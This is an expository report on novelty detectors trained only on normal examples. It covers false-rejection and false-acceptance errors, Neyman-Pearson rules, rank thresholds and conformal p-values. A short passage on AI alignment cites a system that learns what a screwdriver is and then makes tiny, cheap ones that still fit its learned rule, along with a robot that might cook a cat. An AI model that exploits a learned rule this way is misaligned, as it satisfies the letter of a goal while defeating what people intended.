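# One-sided error guarantees for novelty detectors trained only on positive examples

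## False rejection, false acceptance and training on normal examples alone

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new observation is of the same kind as the observations a system learned from. Banks use it to catch card payments that don't look like the customer's own, and engineers use it to notice when a pump starts to vibrate oddly. It is also called anomaly detection, outlier detection and one-class classification. Some authors distinguish between these terms, but *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) drops the distinctions because the methods are essentially the same.

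Novelty detection differs from ordinary classification in its training data. *One-class classification* (Tax, 2001) starts with a classifier that has learned to tell apples from pears. Given a lump of dirt, it will still answer "apple" or "pear", since it has no third answer. A novelty detector should accept the apples and pears and reject the dirt, but it has to learn this from apples and pears alone. Such a detector can come with a proof that it will rarely reject another good apple, but a guarantee that it will rarely accept dirt is much harder to get.

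### Scores, thresholds and the acceptance region

The detector learns from examples called *normal instances*. ("Normal" here means "of the expected kind". This report always calls the bell curve Gaussian.) The usual model treats them as independent draws from a single probability distribution, the *source distribution* P0. For a machine monitor, P0 would describe which vibration readings a healthy machine can give and how often each occurs. Outside a few special cases, such as some laws of physics, nobody knows P0, and the detector has to learn from a sample drawn from it.

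An *anomaly* is an instance that the detector should reject. Anomalies come from a second distribution, the *anomaly distribution* P1. In the basic setting, the learner has neither a formula for P1 nor any examples drawn from it.

Most detectors give each instance a *score*, a number that is higher for stranger instances. They accept the instance if its score is at or below a *threshold* and reject it otherwise. The accepted instances form the *acceptance region*. A simple detector that Ruff and colleagues describe draws a ball around the training data. The score is the distance from the centre of the ball, the threshold is the radius, and the acceptance region is the ball. More elaborate detectors have the same three parts, but they estimate how densely the normal instances lie around each point and give high scores where the density is low.

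Somebody has to pick the threshold. According to Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, practitioners often do it by intuition or by looking at a plot, and then can't say how often the detector will flag normal observations by mistake. The more disciplined way is to start from the error. The user names a *false-rejection limit* α, the highest rate of mistaken rejections that they will put up with, say 5%, and then sets the threshold to respect it. (Conformal p-values, which rank a new score among the scores of held-out normal instances, are one tool for this.)

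### Two errors and their confusing names

A detector of this kind can go wrong in two ways. It can reject a normal instance, which is a *false rejection*, or accept an anomaly, which is a *false acceptance*. Writing A for the acceptance region, the two rates are

- false-rejection rate = P0(X is outside A), the share of normal instances that the detector rejects;
- false-acceptance rate = P1(X is inside A), the share of anomalies that it accepts.

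The formula for the false-rejection rate contains P0 and the one for the false-acceptance rate contains P1, and nearly all the difficulty of the subject comes from that difference. The false-rejection rate can be estimated from normal instances held out of training. If the detector rejects 52 of 1,000 such instances, the rate is about 5%. Estimating the false-acceptance rate this way requires anomalies. Tax calls this the main complication of one-class classification, because the rates on the normal side can be estimated but "nothing is known" about those on the other side.

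A low false-rejection rate is not much of an achievement by itself, because a detector that accepts everything has a rate of zero. Ruff and colleagues make the same point about their ball, which will enclose all the training data if it is large enough. It is harder to keep the ball small enough to leave the anomalies outside.

The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" are useful because "false positive" has opposite meanings in anomaly detection and concept learning. In anomaly detection, a "positive" is an alarm, so a false positive is a false alarm about a normal instance. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) use the term this way in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, as do Hennhöfer and colleagues. In concept learning, where the aim is to learn what falls under a concept such as "apple", a "positive" is an instance of the concept, so a false positive is something the learner wrongly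 accepts. Tax uses the term in this second sense.

| What happens | Plain name | In anomaly detection | In concept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector rejects a normal instance | False rejection | False positive, type I error | False negative, error of the first kind |
| The detector accepts an anomaly | False acceptance | False negative, type II error | False positive, error of the second kind |

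So a guarantee of "at most 5% false positives" could refer to either error, depending on who wrote it. The terms "type I" and "type II" are safer, at least here, because Tax counts the rejection of a normal instance as a type I error, as do Ruff and colleagues. The label for the training examples is ambiguous too. Blanchard and colleagues discuss earlier work on learning from "positive" examples and remark that they tend to think of those examples as negative.

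### One detector and three kinds of anomaly

For example, suppose each instance is a single measurement. Let P0 be the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the score be the distance from 0. The detector accepts every value between −1.96 and 1.96. About 95% of a standard Gaussian lies in that interval, so the false-rejection rate is about 5%.

Suppose first that the anomalies are also Gaussian, with the same standard deviation but mean 4. The detector accepts an anomaly only if it falls below 1.96, which is 2.04 standard deviations below the anomalies' mean. About 2% of them do, so the detector performs very well in this case, which is the one people tend to have in mind when they think of novelty detectors.

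If the mean of the anomalies moves to 1, the upper edge of the acceptance region lies 0.96 standard deviations above the new mean. With the same threshold, the detector now accepts about 83% of the anomalies.

In the last case the anomalies cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each edge of the acceptance region is 19.6 of these standard deviations from 0, so the detector accepts practically all of them. They look more normal than the normal instances because their scores are lower on average.

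The false-rejection rate is 5% in all three cases because it depends only on P0 and the acceptance region, and neither changes.

To show whether a stricter threshold fixes the bad cases, the table gives the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as the user tolerates more false rejections.

| False-rejection rate | Acceptance region | Anomalies with mean 4 | Anomalies with mean 1 | Anomalies packed around 0 |
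|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.58 to 2.58 | 8% | 94% | practically 100% |
| 5% | −1.96 to 1.96 | 2% | 83% | practically 100% |
| 20% | −1.28 to 1.28 | 0.3% | 60% | practically 100% |

Strictness helps with the first two kinds of anomaly, and Ruff and colleagues recommend a larger α where missing an anomaly does serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection. It also causes many false alarms, which is a problem for a system that monitors a large stream of data. Strictness is almost no help against the packed anomalies. To reject even half of them, the detector would have to shrink its acceptance region to roughly −0.067 to 0.067, and it would then also reject about 95% of the normal instances.

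A detector that accepts everything except the values between −0.063 and 0.063 does better against the packed anomalies, catching about 47% of them. That gap also holds 5% of P0, so the false-rejection rate is the same as before. But this detector accepts practically every anomaly with mean 4, which the ordinary detector almost never did. We can't tell from the normal instances which detector is better, because both reject 5% of them on average.

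The ordinary interval looks much more sensible because it is the shortest set that holds 95% of P0, but choosing the smallest set amounts to a guess about the anomalies. Blanchard and colleagues show that rejecting wherever the density of P0 is low is the best rule if the anomalies are spread evenly over the range of the normal instances. They add that such methods can do arbitrarily badly when the anomalies are far from evenly spread and still overlap heavily with P0. The even spread is a reasonable default, but it is an assumption and not something learned from the data. Tax adopts it openly for cases where there are no examples of anomalies, and concedes that nobody can check it without them.

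Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point in a region where P0 has low probability. This definition excludes the packed anomalies, since nothing at the very centre of the normal range can count as one. It suits someone looking for improbable observations, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep out a particular sort of thing that looks ordinary on the available measurements. In an example from the same review, a dog whose fur resembles a certain cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than some cats are to each other. A detector trained on the raw pixels of cat photographs may well accept the dog, and its owner would rightly call that a mistake. Better measurements might separate dogs from cats, but Tax points out that examples of one class alone make it very hard to decide which measurements best separate that class from everything else.

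### Why the anomalies are missing

All of this matters more because anomalies often can't be collected. In machine monitoring, normal readings are easy to get because the machine produces them all day, but a full set of faulty readings would require, as Tax puts it, "the destruction of the machine in all possible ways". The problem is milder for rare diseases, where some cases exist, but they are few and a specialist has to label each one.

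A company can train a detector on records of the attacks it has noticed on its network. Those records may be a poor guide to the next attack, though, because intruders have good reason to do something different.

A more basic obstacle than these practical ones is that normal instances have something in common, whereas anomalies are everything else. Ruff and colleagues conclude that even when labelled anomalies are available, they seldom fully represent any "anomaly class". Known anomalies can still improve a detector a good deal, and where they are scarce, one technique uses large collections of unrelated material, such as stock photographs, in their place during training. The review warns that this material may not resemble the anomalies the detector will meet in use. Some anomalies are also outcomes that nobody has imagined yet, so nobody could have put them in a training set.

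The guarantee on false rejection also assumes that the training sample and future normal instances come from the same distribution, P0. Ruff and colleagues think it rather rare in practice to have a training sample that is certainly free of anomalies; more often people assume that most of it is normal. Normal behaviour can also drift, for instance when a new camera or a change in the lighting alters every image. In the Gaussian example, the false rejection rate stays at 5% however the anomalies change, but a change in P0 would alter it. If the mean of the normal instances moved from 0 to 1, the detector would reject about 17% of them. The assumption is still fairly modest, and it can at least be tested on fresh normal instances.

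### The question

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, took an interest in this because a goal learned from good examples should exclude strange cases that merely satisfy the learned rule. Taylor et al. (2016) describe a system that learns what a screwdriver is from thousands of examples and then makes extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper and still fit the rule. In *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the remedy "conservative concepts" and gave the example of a cooking robot that, when in doubt, should assume that cats aren't food.

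A false rejection by the robot's detector makes dinner duller, but a false acceptance means the robot cooks the cat. A bank might weigh the two errors differently. In either case, anyone relying on a detector needs to know which of its two errors can be bounded in advance, and under what assumptions.

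## The Neyman–Pearson rule when no anomalies are available

Statisticians were weighing two unequal errors against each other long before anyone trained a novelty detector. Neyman and Pearson (1933) asked how best to test a hypothesis, such as the hypothesis that an observation comes from P0. Their approach puts a limit on one error and then makes the other as small as possible. For a novelty detector with acceptance region A, that means:

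- keep P0(X is outside A), the false-rejection rate, at or below α;
- among all the regions that satisfy this, choose the one with the smallest P1(X is inside A), the false-acceptance rate.

Minimising the total number of mistakes can produce a bad detector when anomalies are rare. *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of a test for tumours of which one in a thousand is malignant. The test raises a false alarm for about 1% of the benign tumours, so its total error is also about 1%, but it misses half of the malignant ones. Unlike the Neyman–Pearson criterion, total error also depends on how common anomalies are, which someone who has only seen normal instances doesn't know.

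### The best rule against a known kind of anomaly

For someone who knows both distributions, the best rule is simple. Write p0 and p1 for the densities of P0 and P1. The *density ratio* p1(x)/p0(x) is how many times more probable the instance x is under the anomaly distribution than under the source distribution. The detector should reject the instances whose ratio is above a cut-off c, with c set so that the false-rejection rate is exactly α. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no other rule with a false-rejection rate of at most α accepts fewer anomalies. (If many instances share the same ratio, it may be impossible to hit α exactly, and the tester then tosses a biased coin for the instances right at the cut-off.)

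Each part of the range that the detector rejects adds some false rejections and catches some anomalies. The Neyman–Pearson rule catches the most anomalies for a given false rejection rate α by first rejecting the parts that catch the most anomalies per false rejection, and stopping when the rate reaches α.

The proof is short. Let R be the region that the lemma's rule rejects, and let R′ be any other rejection region with P0(R′) ≤ α. Their overlap counts equally for both, so only the differences matter. In the part of R outside R′, p1 is greater than c·p0. In the part of R′ outside R, p1 is at most c·p0. Subtracting one part from the other gives

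P1(R) − P1(R′) ≥ c · [P0(R) − P0(R′)] ≥ 0,

where the last step holds because P0(R) equals α and P0(R′) doesn't exceed it. So R catches at least as many anomalies as R′.

In the Gaussian example, P0 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the anomaly distribution P1 has mean 4 and the same standard deviation, the density ratio is e^(4x−8), which rises with x, so rejecting high ratios means rejecting high values. Since 5% of P0 lies above 1.645, the best rule rejects everything above that value. It accepts about 0.9% of the anomalies, compared with 2% for the symmetric interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The ratio at 1.645 is only about 0.24, so the rule rejects some values that are about four times as probable under P0 as under P1. It does so because the user allows 5% false rejections, and a higher cutoff would accept more anomalies.

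The same rule fails completely if the anomalies have mean −4. The table compares it with three others, all of which reject 5% of the normal instances.

| The detector rejects | Accepts of anomalies with mean 4 | Accepts of anomalies with mean −4 | Accepts of anomalies packed around 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| values above 1.645 | 0.9% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| values below −1.645 | practically 100% | 0.9% | practically 100% |
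| values between −0.063 and 0.063 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 53% |
| values beyond ±1.96 | 2% | 2% | practically 100% |

The best rule against mean 4 has to reject practically all values above 1.645, and the best rule against mean −4 has to reject practically all values below −1.645. A rule limited to 5% false alarms can't do both. Statisticians call a rule *uniformly most powerful* if it is best against every alternative under consideration, and no such rule exists here. The detector with a gap in the middle is the Neyman–Pearson rule for the packed anomalies. The symmetric interval is not best in any column, but it is a decent compromise if the anomalies lie far out on one side or the other.

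The user doesn't always need to know the anomaly distribution P1 exactly. Here it is enough to know that its mean is positive, because the density ratio rises with x for every positive mean, so rejecting values above 1.645 is the best rule against all of them. But the best rule may still perform poorly. This one accepts 74% of anomalies when their mean is 1.

Keeping both errors low also requires the anomalies to be far enough from the normal instances. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) studies how far apart families of distributions must be for some test to meet a set target for each error. In the one-sided Gaussian example, keeping both errors at 5% requires a mean of at least 3.29, which is twice 1.645. The user can't determine from normal instances alone whether the anomalies are that far away.

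### Learning the rule from examples of both kinds

In practice nobody knows p0 and p1. *Neyman–Pearson classification* uses the same criterion but learns the rule from samples. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, extended the theory to a learner whose only information about the two distributions is a set of independent training examples.

Tong credits Cannon and colleagues (2002) with starting this line of work. Their learner counts the mistakes that each rule in a candidate family makes on both samples. It discards the rules whose observed false-rejection rate exceeds α by more than a small margin, then picks the remaining rule that accepts the fewest sampled anomalies. This works if the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. With enough data, the chosen rule is then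 very likely to be almost as good as the best in the family and to have a true false-rejection rate at most slightly above α.

Tong objects to an error rate "slightly above" the target because he thinks a user who asks for 5% should get 5%. He instead estimates the two densities and thresholds their ratio. This requires assumptions about how smooth the densities are, and density estimation becomes very hard when each instance consists of many measurements. For this reason, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) leave the choice of score to the user and concentrate on the threshold in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*.

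In the Neyman–Pearson literature, the user chooses which of the two errors to limit, often the dangerous one. In cancer diagnosis, Tong and colleagues limit the share of sick patients whom the test declares healthy. In another example, they limit the share of state-led mass killings that a warning system fails to predict, using 6,365 observations, of which only 60 preceded such a killing. Setting that limit requires those 60 observations. A user with only normal instances can limit only false rejection, even if false acceptance is much worse. The cooking robot's user, for example, could limit how often it makes dull dinners because of false rejection, but not how often it cooks a cat because of false acceptance.

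### Setting the threshold by rank

Setting the threshold so that 50 of 1,000 held-out normal instances score above it does not ensure that the true false-rejection rate is at most 5%. Tong and colleagues tested this kind of tuning in a simulation with 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 points, about half from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the rest from one with mean 2. They chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-rejection rate at or below 5%, but the true rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

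The cause is sampling variation. A threshold that cuts off 5% of a sample is too low about as often as it is too high, and whenever it is too low, the detector rejects more than 5% of normal instances. A larger sample makes the excess smaller but not much less frequent.

The remedy is to aim a little above the obvious threshold, and the binomial distribution determines how far. The user picks a second number δ, which is the acceptable probability of ending up with a detector whose true false-rejection rate exceeds α. The procedure then has four steps:

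1. Split the normal instances in two and train the score on one part (together with the anomalies, if there are any).
2. Score the n normal instances in the other part and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1−α)^j α^(n−j), summing over j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n.
4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

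To see why this works, let q be the score that a new normal instance exceeds with probability exactly α. The detector breaks the limit only if its threshold, the k-th lowest held-out score, lies below q. That requires at least k of the n held-out scores to lie below q. Each does so independently with probability 1−α, so the probability that at least k do is v(k), which step 4 keeps at or below δ. Tied scores can only lower this probability. The argument holds whatever the shape of P0 or the quality of the score, provided that the held-out instances are independent draws from P0 and played no part in training the score.

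With α and δ both at 5%, this is how many held-out instances may lie above the threshold:

| Held-out normal instances | Number above the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% |

The extra caution makes the detector miss more anomalies. On data from tumour samples, Tong and colleagues found that their procedure generally kept the protected error below its limit but raised the other error. The increase shrinks as the held-out sample grows, because the observed share can get closer to 5%.

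With too few held-out instances the method can't work at all. The most cautious choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest held-out score. Even then the limit fails if all n scores happen to lie below q, which has probability (1−α)^n. So the user needs

(1−α)^n ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ log δ / log(1−α).

The inequality turns round in the last step because log(1−α) is negative. For α = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 58.4, so the smallest usable sample is 59. For α = 0.001 with the same δ it is 2,995. At this δ, the requirement is roughly 3 divided by α. Making δ smaller is much cheaper: with α at 0.05, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only raises the minimum from 59 to 135. (The paper also lists 45 for α = 0.1 with δ = 0.05 and 29 for α = 0.05 with δ = 0.1. By its own formula, those two are the wrong way round.)

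These sample sizes are easy to reach for a healthy pump but hard for a rare disease. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, mention a well-known lung cancer data set with 181 patients, of whom 31 have mesothelioma. Limiting the error on the mesothelioma class to 5%, with δ also at 5%, would require 59 mesothelioma patients in the held-out part alone. They avoid this requirement by assuming that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and calculating the threshold from that model. This removes the minimum sample size, but the guarantee now depends on the Gaussian assumption.

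The rank method is still used with much more complicated scores. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks that classify molecules as harmful or harmless, and reports that leading networks of this type can exceed the intended error limit in 70–90% of repeated experiments without the correction. The binomial argument applies to a network's output as it does to any other score, even if the network is a black box.

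### Taking the anomaly sample away

Only step 1 of the procedure uses anomalies. Without them, the user can train a different score, such as the distance from the centre of the normal instances, and carry out the other steps unchanged. The limit on false rejection still holds, with the same α, δ and minimum sample size.

The second half of the criterion, "make P1(X is inside A) as small as possible", can't be followed without a specified P1. Suppose the score is a random number unrelated to the instance. The rank method will still set a valid threshold, and with probability 95% the detector will reject no more than 5% of normal instances, which is the same guarantee an excellent detector gets. It will also catch no more than 5% of the anomalies, whatever they are. A non-random score can catch even fewer, as the one-sided rule does against anomalies with mean −4.

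Tong and colleagues accept this limitation even though they have anomalies to train on. They note that proving an optimality result for false acceptance requires assumptions about the distributions, and that larger training samples reduce false acceptance without changing the control of false rejection.

Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, worked out how much the anomaly sample matters. They first assume the learner knows P0 perfectly, so all the remaining difficulty comes from P1. The learner uses n anomalies to pick a rule from a fixed family. They then measure the rule's *excess*, which is how much higher its false-acceptance rate is than that of the best rule in the family that respects α.

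The answer depends on whether the family contains two rejection regions such that neither contains the other and together they don't cover everything. "Above 1.645" and "below −1.645" are such a pair. Both satisfy the limit, and the learner needs some anomalies to find out which side they fall on. For families like this one, and for α below one half, the worst-case excess shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. Halving the excess therefore takes four times as many anomalies. Extra normal instances can't replace them, since the learner already knows P0.

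If there is no competing pair, the learner may need no anomalies. Suppose the family contains only rules of the form "reject above t", and P0 is the standard Gaussian. A rule meets the 5% limit if t is at least 1.645, and the rule with t = 1.645 rejects everything the others that meet the limit reject. It is therefore the best rule in the family that meets the limit, whatever P1 is, and its excess is zero.

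This result only compares the rule with others in the same family, so normal instances alone still give no guarantee about how many anomalies the rule accepts. If the anomalies have mean −4, every rule in the family that respects the limit accepts practically all of them, yet the excess is zero. A bound on the excess gives a useful bound on false acceptance only if there is reason to think the family contains a good rule, which is a belief about P1.

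More recent work still depends on examples of anomalies. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) deals with normal instances and anomalies that both change between settings. One of its lemmas bounds the gap between observed and true error in the same way for either class, and the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from that class. Without anomalies, there is no observed error for the anomaly class from which to bound the true error.

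Another approach is to let the classifier abstain. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that the ordinary rule can leave a large type II error, and illustrates this with COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending. It proposes leaving some cases undecided and controlling both errors among the rest. This is attractive when a person can review the undecided cases. But the type II error still depends on the second class, here the anomalies, and a novelty detector with no information about them has no basis for choosing where to abstain.

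### The even spread as a hidden alternative

Many detectors trained only on normal instances work well. Their designers have assumed a distribution P1 for the anomalies, usually without saying so.

The most common recipe, rejecting wherever the density p0 is low, is best against evenly spread anomalies, and the lemma shows why. On the support of P0, which is the range where normal instances can occur, p1 is then a constant u and the density ratio is u/p0(x). That ratio is high exactly where p0 is low. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that a majority of work on novelty detection implicitly adopts this even spread. (For a Gaussian P0 it can't hold literally, because no probability distribution is even over an infinite line. The nearest thing is an even spread over a very wide interval.)

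A low density under P0 only shows that an instance is rare among normal instances. Tong points out that one should also consider how likely the instance is among anomalies before calling it an anomaly.

Designers who look for the smallest region that holds 95% of the normal instances make the same kind of guess. Their search is the Neyman–Pearson criterion with the volume of A in place of P1(A), the share of anomalies inside A.

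Volume also depends on the units. Suppose the measurement x in the Gaussian example is the natural logarithm of a vibration's amplitude. Two engineers have the same healthy readings from the same pump. One looks for the shortest interval of log amplitude that holds 95% of the readings, and the other looks for the shortest interval of amplitude that does.

| The engineer minimises length in | Accepted values of x | Accepted amplitudes | Accepts of anomalies with mean 4 | Accepts of anomalies with mean −4 |
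|---|---|---|---|---|
| log amplitude | −1.96 to 1.96 | 0.14 to 7.10 | 2% | 2% |
| amplitude | −3.65 to 1.65 | 0.03 to 5.19 | 0.9% | 36% |

The second engineer's detector is better at catching violent vibrations but much worse at noticing a pump that has almost stopped vibrating. On the amplitude scale, readings below 0.14 occupy a very short interval, so accepting most of them adds almost nothing to the length of the accepted region, and anomalies spread evenly over amplitudes would rarely fall there. On the log scale, the same readings cover a long range, so accepting them adds much more length. The choice of unit therefore determined how well the detector would catch stalled pumps, though the second engineer may not have considered them.

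The choice can be made explicitly, as in work by Smola and colleagues (2009) that Blanchard and colleagues discuss. That work replaces volume with a reference measure that gives more weight to regions where anomalies are more likely. The learner receives a sample from this measure. In practice, the sample contained both normal instances and anomalies, so the learner was not trained on normal instances alone.

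## Conformal p-values and the exchangeability assumption

A detector can limit false rejections even if its score is poor because the designer guessed wrongly about the anomalies. The rank method does this with one threshold for one value of α. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses the same held-out scores to give each new instance a p-value, so the user learns how unusual the instance is as well as whether the detector rejects it. The standard guarantee for these p-values is easier to prove than the rank method's, but it is weaker because it holds only on average over calibration sets.

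### Ranking a new score among old ones

The usual version is *split conformal detection*, which Hennhöfer and colleagues offer in a Python package called nonconform. It has three steps:

1. As in the rank method, train a score on one part of the normal instances, leave it unchanged, and score the n instances in the other part, the *calibration set*.
2. Score the new instance and calculate its *conformal p-value*, p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).
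3. Reject the instance if p is at most α.

Suppose there are 99 calibration readings from a healthy pump and α is 0.05. If three of them score at least as high as the new reading, p is 4/100 and the detector rejects the new reading. If five do, p is 6/100 and the detector accepts it. In general, the detector rejects a reading that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score (rank 95 of 99 in ascending order), so the conformal test is a threshold rule too.

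The 1 in the numerator counts the new instance itself. Without it, a reading stranger than all 99 calibration readings would get a p-value of zero, even though a normal reading will outscore 99 others about one time in a hundred. With it, p can never fall below 1/(n+1). A reading from a failed pump therefore gets 0.01 however extreme it is, the same as a healthy reading that barely exceeds the other 99. Testing at α = 0.05 requires at least 19 calibration instances, and α = 0.001 requires at least 999, because with fewer the detector accepts every new instance.

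Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call this floor a limitation or perhaps a strength. A method that assumes nothing about the shape of P0 has no basis for very confident statements. An accurate model of P0 would support them, but few users have one.

The rule that the score must stay unchanged after training is easy to break. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in PyOD, a widely used library, don't apply a fixed function after training, so their conformal p-values aren't valid. A developer who tries ten scores on the calibration set and keeps the one with the best results has made a similar mistake and needs a fresh calibration set. A large network that somebody else trained years ago is fine, provided it wasn't trained on the calibration instances.

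Splitting the data is wasteful when normal instances are scarce. Cross-conformal methods train the detector several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and score every instance with a detector that was not trained on it. All the normal instances can then be used for both training and calibration, which lowers the smallest possible p-value. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) reports that these p-values generally outperformed those from a single split and did not systematically violate the error limit. However, the theory behind them is weaker, and the proof below covers only the single split.

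### Why a bad score keeps the guarantee

The proof assumes only that the calibration instances and the new instance are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from P0 are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker requirement than independence, because cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable even though each card affects what can come next.

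Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give the argument in a few lines. Suppose the new instance is normal and no two scores are equal. Line up all n+1 scores from highest to lowest, and let R be the place of the new one. The same fixed function produced every score, so the scores are exchangeable as well, and the new one is equally likely to be in any of the n+1 places. The p-value is simply R/(n+1). Therefore

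P(p ≤ α) = P(R ≤ (n+1)α) = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ / (n+1) ≤ α,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For n = 99 and α = 0.05 the probability is exactly 5/100. For n = 100 it is 5/101, or 4.95%.

If some scores are equal, breaking the ties at random makes all ranks equally likely again. The formula for p instead counts every calibration score tied with the new instance's score as at least as high. The resulting p is at least as large as it would be under random tie-breaking, so ties never cause extra rejections.

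As with the rank method, the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. If the score is the same for every instance, each new instance ties with all n calibration scores, so p is always 1 and the detector accepts everything. Reversing the score's sign makes the detector reject the most typical 5% of normal instances, which is still within the limit on false alarms.

The argument also doesn't cover anomalies, since an anomaly isn't exchangeable with the calibration set and its rank among the calibration scores can have any distribution. A large p-value therefore isn't evidence that an instance came from P0, even though a small one is evidence that it didn't. In the Gaussian example, with distance from 0 as the score, the anomalies packed around 0 have an average p-value of about 0.94, compared with about 0.5 for normal instances.

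Since validity doesn't depend on the choice of score, much of the current research looks for scores that detect more anomalies. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study events in continuous time, such as timestamped activity on a network. They design two scores that respond to different kinds of abnormal pattern and combine them with a Bonferroni correction, which in its simplest form doubles the smaller of the two p-values. A normal instance gets a doubled value of 0.05 or less only if at least one p-value is at most 0.025, and the probability of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. Doubling also raises the smallest possible p-value to 2/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration instances, so α = 0.05 requires 39 calibration instances instead of 19. Zhang and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on synthetic and real data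 while controlling the false-rejection rate. The choice of scores still reflects a view about which anomalies are likely.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 5% in the proof is an average over random draws of both the new instance and the calibration set. An engineer usually collects one calibration set and uses it for years, so she cares about the false-rejection rate given that set, which may be higher or lower than 5%.

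For a continuous score, the exact distribution of this rate does not depend on P0 or the score. The detector with n = 99 and α = 0.05 rejects any point that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score. The share of P0 above that score follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a true rate above 5%, nearly 10% give a rate above 8%, and 2.5% give a rate above 10%.

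| Calibration instances | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 44% | 28% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 48% | 8% |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 49% | practically 0% |

Small values of α need especially large calibration sets, because the relative spread of the true rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(nα). Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration instances and α = 1%, the true rate is quite possibly above 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of this is about 3%.

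The rank method already deals with this for one α chosen in advance. With 99 held-out instances and δ = 5%, it allows only one of them above the threshold, where the conformal test allows four. The engineer can be 95% confident that her own detector rejects at most 5% of normal instances, but on average it will reject only 2%. In the Gaussian example, a detector that rejects 2% of normal instances accepts 5% of the anomalies with mean 4 and 91% of those with mean 1, up from 2% and 83% for a detector that rejects 5% of normal instances.

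Statisticians have called such an acceptance region a *tolerance region* since the work of Wilks, Wald and Tukey in the 1940s. It is a set that contains at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. The rank method needs 59 held-out instances to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, which is the sample size for a one-sided tolerance limit at the same levels.

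Bates and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee from one threshold to all thresholds at once, using what they call *calibration-conditional* p-values. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the following holds for every t between 0 and 1 at once: a normal instance has probability at most t of receiving a p-value of t or less. The user can therefore choose α after seeing the p-values.

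Bates and colleagues construct them by bounding the true share of P0 that scores above the i-th highest calibration score, for each i from 1 to n. This share averages i/(n+1) but varies from one calibration set to another. They compute bounds b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1−δ, all n shares lie below their respective bounds. An instance whose ordinary p-value is i/(n+1) then gets bᵢ instead.

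With 1,000 calibration instances and δ = 10%, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. Most of the work went into keeping the bounds tight for small p-values, which decide what the detector rejects. An older bound adds the same amount to every p-value and would turn 0.001 into about 0.04. (The paper gives this last figure as more than 0.1, but its own formula doesn't.)

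### From one alarm to a list of alarms

An operator who screens thousands of instances often cares about the share of flagged instances that are normal. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent, with α at 5%. It can expect about 50 false alarms and at most 10 real ones, so at least roughly five in six alarms will be false. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of this share, which counts as zero when nothing is flagged.

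The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to limit the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values of all m new instances from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, where α is now the limit on that rate. It then flags the k instances with the smallest p-values.

The p-values of different instances are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new p-value is too small. The correlation between any two p-values of normal instances is only 1/(n+2), but its effect grows when many p-values are combined. Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to check whether a batch contains any anomaly, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new instances as calibration instances, the false alarm rate is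 about 20%, and for the worst tenth of calibration sets it is about 72% or more. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the average false discovery rate within its limit despite this dependence.

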